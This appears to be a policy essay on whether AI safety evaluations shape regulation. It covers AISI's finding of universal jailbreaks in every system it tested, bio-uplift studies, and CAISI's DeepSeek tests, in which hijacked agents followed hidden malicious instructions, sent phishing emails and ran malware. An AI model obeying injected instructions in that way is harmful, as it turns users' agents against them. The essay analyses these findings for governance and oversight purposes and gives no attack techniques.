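In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration decided that nicotine was a drug and that it could therefore regulate cigarettes. Tobacco companies sued. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that the agency had amply shown how much tobacco harmed public health, but ruled by five votes to four that Congress had not given the agency the power to regulate cigarettes. Congress did not grant that power until 2009.

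The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was in a similar position in October 2026 when he told developers, according to the Cabinet Office, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He had to ask because the UK has no law on frontier AI that would let him forbid a release. The committee of MPs listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as another gap. A power to impose short, renewable suspensions, which would have suited Fable 5, would cover the urgent cases.

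### Britain: a jailbreak for every system

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first reported in May 2024 that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In a later, much larger exercise described by Raconteur, 1.8 million attempts on 22 unnamed models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in December 2025 that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. By then it had studied more than 30 systems. In the spring of 2026 it found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch.

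The finding reached everyone who could have used it. A government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the institute uses its results in its daily work with AI companies, national security agencies and foreign partners. Ministers also promoted the December report.

Developers did respond. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. AISI's testing probably contributed, because AISI tells developers about the vulnerabilities it finds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes how the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, reduces the risk and tests again. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for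 universal jailbreaks in that model.

Parliament has passed no law on the subject. In January 2025 the government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* noted press reports that the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and make AISI more independent. In November 2026 the committee of MPs wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

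Ministers kept the possibility of intervening open for most of the year. In September, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, the government said it would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules for essential services, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. On 30 November, the prime minister called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

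In a speech the following Saturday, 5 December, Metreweli proposed making independent testing before release an established requirement, and compared it with the safety assessments of aircraft and medicines. Speaking the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He worried mainly that Britain would lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026).

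So the dependence that weakens AISI's position has become an argument against the law that could end it. Reynolds has a point about leverage, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. The threat is also real. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) reports that as early as July, Byrne told ministers the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks. Narayan's answer was to build bargaining power by buying chips from more suppliers and eventually designing them in Britain, which will take years.

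But Reynolds went too far in saying that no single country could pass such a law. Byrne replied that Parliament could set terms for AI sold in Britain. China has such a law for chatbots, and American developers still sell in the EU under the AI Act, though some products have arrived there late. A modest first law could require companies to show AISI any model they already plan to sell in Britain. That requirement would give them little reason to leave.

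The finding was also hard to legislate on. If every system fails a test, an official can't use the result to decide which one to restrict. A law against releasing any model that AISI could jailbreak would have stopped all of them. The institute did not name or rank models in its report, and Computer Weekly noted that the institute was careful not to present its results as policy recommendations. The effort needed to break each model would have been far more useful to a legislator, because it varied so much. A rule could require safeguards to withstand a stated number of hours of expert attack, and the number could be raised as safeguards improve.

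The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasised the progress. It acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable but added that "huge strides are being made". Both statements were true. Together they suggested that the companies were dealing with the problem, and nobody had to say how much protection would be enough.

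### Biology: two developers warn about their own models

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, which it had been able to do for earlier models. It had not established that the model was dangerous. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. The uplift ratio of about 2.5 was below the level of 5 that Anthropic associated with a significant extra risk, but too close to it for the company to dismiss.

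OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. Both companies added filters and monitoring, then released their products.

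The government's AI Security Institute soon found similar evidence in its own study, in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates would be smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. These results also concern writing instructions, which is easier than following them.

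Both companies announced their decisions publicly, but no government restricted either product. The closest American response was the AI Action Plan, which the White House published six days after OpenAI's announcement. In the plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for biological risks and said that federally funded laboratories should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. But an executive order on 5 May had already required officials to revise the screening rules within 90 days, a deadline they missed. The companies' warnings probably reinforced a policy that was already being developed.

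The results may have had more influence in California. In June 2025, an expert group convened by the governor reported that evidence of AI contributing to biological and other weapons risks had grown since the group's March draft. Anthropic had announced its decision between the two versions. The governor's office later described SB 53 as building on the group's report. The law fines developers that break their own frameworks, which gives some legal force to commitments like these.

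Otherwise, governments mostly relied on the companies' own measures. That was reasonable for those two products, because a ban would have removed useful tools whose developers were already taking the risk seriously. But it did nothing about developers that took the risk less seriously. That same July, xAI released Grok 4, another leading model, and did not publish a safety report on it until August. A rule that applied to any model with similar biological ability would have covered all three companies. Screening DNA orders also protects against people who plan an attack with an open-weight model or without AI.

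### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. In simulated tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominated.

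By then many authorities had already made up their minds about DeepSeek. Texas banned its app from government devices in January 2025, and Australia and New York followed in February. They mainly feared that users' data would reach the Chinese government, which a test of the model's abilities could neither confirm nor refute. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The law defined the banned models by who had made them and who owned the company, so a good score would not have exempted them.

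No published regulatory decision appears to cite the DeepSeek evaluation, or the 2026 assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, as its reason. The reports may have helped private buyers, as Senator Budd argued, but that would be hard to show without asking the buyers. The evaluations were of almost no use in deciding on the bans.

The bans weren't necessarily wrong, since a government can refuse to send its data abroad without testing how well a chatbot writes code. But the hijacking result raised a different concern. Even if a hospital runs an open DeepSeek model on its own servers and sends nothing to China, an attacker could still trick the hospital's agent into running malware. A purchasing rule could set a maximum hijacking rate for models from any country. Purchasing decisions would then depend on CAISI's figures, and an American model with a poor score would fail too. The results would also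 be more persuasive abroad if the politician announcing them did not treat them as a national victory.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, covers 14 hazards, including asbestos and BSE. It records when the first credible warning of each appeared and what governments did about it. Governments often took a very long time to act. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain introduced its first specific controls only in the early 1930s.

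The agency drew 12 lessons. It advised governments to look for gaps in their knowledge, keep monitoring a product after approving it, and stop regulators from becoming dependent on the industries they oversee. It also warned against "paralysis by analysis" and wanted governments to reduce a potential harm once they had reasonable grounds for concern.

However, most of the 14 hazards turned out to be serious, so the cases can't show how often warnings prove wrong. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to answer this objection by reviewing 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged that only four really were. In many of the others, the risk was real or the science was still unsettled. Their result weakens the claim that precaution is usually needless, but it doesn't give the share of all warnings that are false, because people soon forget false alarms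 that nobody acted on.

One of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 recipients. Officials stopped the programme in December.

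Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Making the vaccine was a sensible precaution, but officials tied it to a plan for immediate use, without setting a point at which they would reconsider. Russell Alexander, a public health professor and outside adviser, asked what evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody gave him a proper answer. The export controls on Fable 5 had the same fault, because the first letter did not specify what result would end them.

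When a weak finding leads to strong action and turns out to be a false alarm, people may also ignore the next warning, even if it is true, as Israel's experience in 1973 suggests.

Governments have sometimes been right to do nothing about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released the model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 several researchers warned that chatbots could help terrorists plan biological attacks. The research organisation RAND then asked teams to plan such attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. It reported in January 2024 that the chatbot had made no statistically significant difference to the quality of the plans. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect, but restricting those models would probably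 have achieved very little. The results from 2025 concerned much stronger models, so RAND's finding was out of date by then.

### How much evidence should come before AI rules

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden jump in capability could leave them no time to prepare. The report described two partial solutions that companies and governments were developing: if-then commitments, and requirements for evidence of safety before release.

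*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and a group of mostly American academics, argues that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should produce more of it. It says governments could encourage developers to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Many of the same academics have argued that officials should ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic relied on the same idea when it showed that other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

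In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. Researchers mostly study the harms that are easiest to measure, and companies control much of the information about the rest. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research as a way to avoid regulation, and AI companies have similar reasons to do so.

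Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict what companies may do from rules that only make them reveal or record something. They propose 15 goals for rules of the second kind, such as registering powerful models, reporting incidents, letting outsiders assess models and protecting whistleblowers. They argue that governments shouldn't demand proof of harm before adopting such rules, because governments would get that proof through the rules.

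Both groups would therefore support most of the measures that Britain lacks, such as independent tests and mandatory incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues offer little support to a minister who rejects those measures because the evidence is incomplete, since they want the government to collect more. Under disclosure rules, small companies may struggle with the paperwork, and officials can collect reports that nobody reads. But these drawbacks are small compared with those of taking a product off the market.

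The main disagreement is about restrictions and who loses if the evidence never arrives. Marginal risk is a fair test for a model on its developer's servers, since the developer can withdraw it quickly if new evidence appears. It is a riskier standard for open weights, because evidence of misuse can only come after release. A government could reasonably make a developer wait a few weeks for tests before publishing the weights of a very capable model, even if the evidence is too weak to justify taking a hosted model offline.

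## Checking whether a finding made a difference

Governments sometimes act soon after a test result for unrelated reasons. The White House called for DNA screening six days after OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT agent, for example, but officials were already due to revise the screening rules. To judge whether a finding had any influence, an investigator has to work out what officials would have done without it.

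### Three ways to use a finding

The answer also depends on what counts as using a finding. *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) criticises the usual picture, in which an official starts with a question, looks for research, weighs it and applies it to a decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss had already doubted that picture in 1977, when she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in Conaway). *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven ways of thinking about research use. Researchers often reduce them to three: officials use research to make a decision, to see a problem differently, or to justify a choice they have already made.

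If Chinese officials refuse to register a chatbot because it scored 85% and the pass mark is 90%, they have used a test result to make a decision. This kind of use is the easiest to check because the rule links the score to the action.

California's expert group used findings in the second way. No single test required the state to act, but the group's report helped shape how legislators understood the problem before they passed SB 53. This kind of influence can take years and may leave no citation, so an audit that only counts citations will miss much of it.

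When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promoted CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, he used it to justify an existing policy. The administration had already made American dominance in AI its goal, and the policy would have been the same if DeepSeek had done better. Using a result this way isn't necessarily dishonest, since the result may be accurate and the policy sound.

### What documents would exist if the finding mattered

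Process tracing is a method for working out what caused a single event. The investigator lists the rival explanations, asks what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. Some evidence is much more telling than the rest. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera described a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, and a "smoking-gun test", which strongly supports an explanation that passes but only slightly weakens one that fails.

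A finding can influence a decision only if it reaches officials before they decide, which makes timing a hoop test for influence. The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes can't explain the emergency directive on the 737 MAX, because the directive came first. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 reached officials before they decided on export controls, so it could have caused them, but the NSA reportedly wanted the controls already.

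Internal documents could help decide between the two explanations, and the table lists what an investigator might expect to find in them. It is best to write such a list before opening the files, because afterwards almost any document can seem to fit a favourite theory.

| Document | If Amazon's report caused the controls | If officials had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the Commerce Department's letter | The first dates from 11 or 12 June | One is older than Amazon's report |
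| The NSA's earlier advice | It recommends controls only if the safeguards fail | It recommends controls in any case |
| Officials' messages after Amazon's call | They ask how serious the bypass is and what else could fix it | They discuss timing and how to explain the decision |
| Papers on lifting the controls | They depend mainly on tests of the new filter | They depend mainly on other matters, such as foreign access |

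An older draft of the letter would be nearly conclusive evidence for the second explanation. Of these documents, only Lutnick's letters to Anthropic are public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

A citation in a decision memo is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because officials like to cite evidence that supports them, whether or not it influenced their decision. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a finding influenced a decision, and the memo has a 95% chance of mentioning the finding if it did and a 30% chance if it didn't. A mention then raises the probability of influence from 50% to 76%, while the lack of one lowers it to about 7%. These figures are invented, but when the file is complete, an auditor can often be more confident that an uncited finding had no influence than that a cited one did. A missing citation is not good evidence about classified findings,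 because officials may have to leave them out of the memo.

The investigator also has to estimate what would have happened without the finding, usually by looking for a similar case that lacked one. For example, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but published no finding about that model. So officials might well have restricted Fable 5 in some way even if Amazon had found nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the Fable 5 episode had probably changed how officials treated every new model. Still, it suggests that Amazon's report affected the timing and severity of the controls more than whether the government intervened at all.

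### Experiments with officials

Process tracing can explain one decision at a time. To measure how much evidence affects officials on average, researchers can choose at random which of them receive it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. The researchers then offered them the result of a real study. On average, the officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see it. Those who saw it moved their estimates towards it on average, although about a quarter didn't change theirs. They gave larger studies more weight, but less than the statistics would justify. A study in Colombia was about 11 times as large as one in Jamaica, yet the officials gave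 it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs.

The second experiment tested whether evidence changed policy. At a convention for 1,818 mayors, the researchers randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of them attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached 81% of them. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

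That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation itself raised use by only about four points. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

Officials don't always act on evidence they helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Each trial tested a small change to a message from the city, such as a simpler letter about unpaid fines. The changes were cheap, and the cities had already approved them. The researchers later asked every department involved whether it had kept the new version.

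| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| The contact still worked there | 33% |
| The city had sent no such message before the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

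The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Whether the city already had a routine for sending the message mattered most. It made a difference of 55 percentage points, while experts had predicted 11. In a later survey, city staff said that having leaders make adoption a priority would help most, and that stronger evidence would be among the least helpful changes. DellaVigna and colleagues did not randomly assign existing messages to cities, so something else about those trials could explain part of the gap, but the gap was about as large when they compared trials within the same city.

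Officials may also misread the evidence they do receive. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, mainly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants gave their expectations of a programme, saw invented study results, and then gave their expectations again. The results were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and were shown with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

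Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the intervals, though the evidence for this was statistically weaker. After six typical studies, people with both biases would expect an effect about 9% larger than an unbiased person would, and their range of uncertainty would be 31% too narrow. Policymakers were more confident than researchers at the start, although they knew less about the programmes. Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news among their mayors, so this bias may depend on the people or the subject.

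### What carries over to AI regulators

Vivalt and Coville found that people took precision into account better when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals. AI testers can therefore help officials by writing "nine of 43 runs" alongside "between 11% and 35%". Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own. If officials who regulate AI are similar, a hospital regulator may be more persuaded by an attack on a simulated hospital network than by one on a generic company.

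The example of the American cities also suggests that testers should look for an existing procedure that can use their findings. A finding about how easily attackers can hijack AI agents could go into the next revision of a purchasing rule, which someone already has to write and sign, whereas a recommendation for a new licensing system has no such procedure. Most AI findings also lack an existing procedure, so their poor record may be due as much to that as to weak evidence.

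Other results may not apply to AI. Reminder letters are cheap, and nobody lobbies against them. A Brazilian mayor can adopt them without asking another institution, whereas restricting an AI model may cost a company a lot of money and require a legal power that the official lacks. The Brazilian researchers also waited over a year to measure adoption, by which time an AI finding would probably be out of date. A bias towards good news could make officials too quick to accept a reassuring safety test, but nobody has shown that this happens with AI.

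There are also far too few AI regulators for an experiment on the Brazilian scale, but AISI could run a smaller one on its routine reports to government departments. It could add a named recipient and a reply date to a random half of them, then compare what happened to the two halves. Urgent reports should be left out of the experiment, because all of them should have a named recipient and a reply date.

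### Four measures an auditor could collect

An auditor can't trace every decision in detail, but a few simple counts would show where findings get lost.

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings with a named recipient | Count only people or offices with the power to act, or a duty to pass the finding to someone who has it | Testers could name an official who never reads the report |
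| Days to a written reply | Give the median for the findings that got a reply, and the share that got none | An automatic acknowledgement could count as a reply |
| Share of decisions citing a finding | List all relevant decisions first, then check each one | Officials could cite findings that changed nothing |
| Share of decisions not to act with recorded reasons | Divide the explained cases by all findings that led to no action | A stock phrase could serve as the reason every time |

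The share of findings that get no reply matters because the median reply time leaves them out. If an authority answers four of ten findings in five days and ignores the other six, its median reply time is still five days.

Even if a high share of decisions cite evaluation findings, that doesn't prove the findings influenced them, just as the FDA's frequent agreement with its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees changed its decisions. Officials will probably add citations once they know an auditor is counting them. The auditor could guard against this by tracing a few decisions through the files each year. These need to be chosen at random because officials would otherwise offer their best cases.

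### The measures applied to AISI's trends report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, is a fair test of whether a finding made a difference, because the government said how it would use the results. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (AISI, 2025) says the report will "inform policy decisions". The table covers one of the report's main findings, that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

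| Measure | What the public record contains | Can an outsider fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | Broad groups, including AI companies and national security partners, but no official who has to respond | Yes for the published report, and the answer is none. No for private briefings |
| Days to a written reply | No deadline and no formal reply | No |
| Decisions citing the finding | No decision named in the factsheet, and no list of relevant decisions to check | No |
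| Reasons for not acting | A general preference for flexible regulation over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules" | Only in part, because the reason doesn't address the jailbreaks |

The report may have had an effect despite these gaps. Developers have strengthened some safeguards, and a minister may have read a private summary and decided that those changes were enough. But outsiders can't check whether that happened, which makes it hard to hold ministers to account.

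The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending for Parliament, could fill in much of the table because it has a legal right to see departments' papers. Freedom of information requests would help less, since officials can withhold papers on national security and on policy they are still developing. The government could make audits and requests unnecessary for most findings by publishing a one-line entry for each finding, with the responsible minister, the date of the reply and the decision. The entry could leave out the technical details of the jailbreak.

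### A simulated regulator

A simulation can rerun events with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a real government. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, simulates the AI market over 40 months. The simulation has six fictional developers, a testing organisation, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers.

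Each developer has a separate level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety. Every month it divides its budget between research, safety and product work. The tester publishes benchmark scores, incidents occur at random, and customers choose between models partly on the scores and partly on experience. In one version, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, while in the other, the developers, funders and regulator follow fixed rules.

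The regulator sees scores, market shares, incidents and headlines, but not the developers' true abilities. Under the fixed rules, it responds more strongly as a developer's incident rate passes 5%, 15% and 25%. It can order an audit, which slows the developer's research by 15% for three months but can't block a release. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share after a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later.

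The researchers mainly studied what happens when testers keep benchmark questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them. They measured the gap between each developer's score and how well its model served customers. With language models making the decisions, switching from public to secret benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Under the fixed rules, the switch narrowed the gap on nine.

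The gap can widen because a secret test may weight skills slightly differently from the public one. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for medical knowledge. If a public clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores about 0.61. If the secret version weights them equally, the model scores 0.65, although it is no more useful to doctors.

This result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They list 12 assumptions and describe only one, a three-month delay in publishing secret scores, as fitted to outside data. They chose the benchmark weights themselves, and those weights affect every score. When they started the fixed-rule version with a different set of benchmarks, the gap never widened for clinical or legal reasoning. When they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. The researchers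 present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not forecasts.

They did not test whether a regulator acts on a finding, and the simulation isn't yet well suited to that question. The language models playing developers aren't told when the regulator intervenes and can only see the effects. But researchers could adapt the simulation by running the same 40 months many times with the same random incidents, and showing the regulator an alarming test result in half of the runs. The difference in the regulator's decisions between the two halves would directly measure the finding's influence. This regulator would be a language model with no minister, lawyers or budget, so the results would be most useful for suggesting what an auditor should look for in real files.
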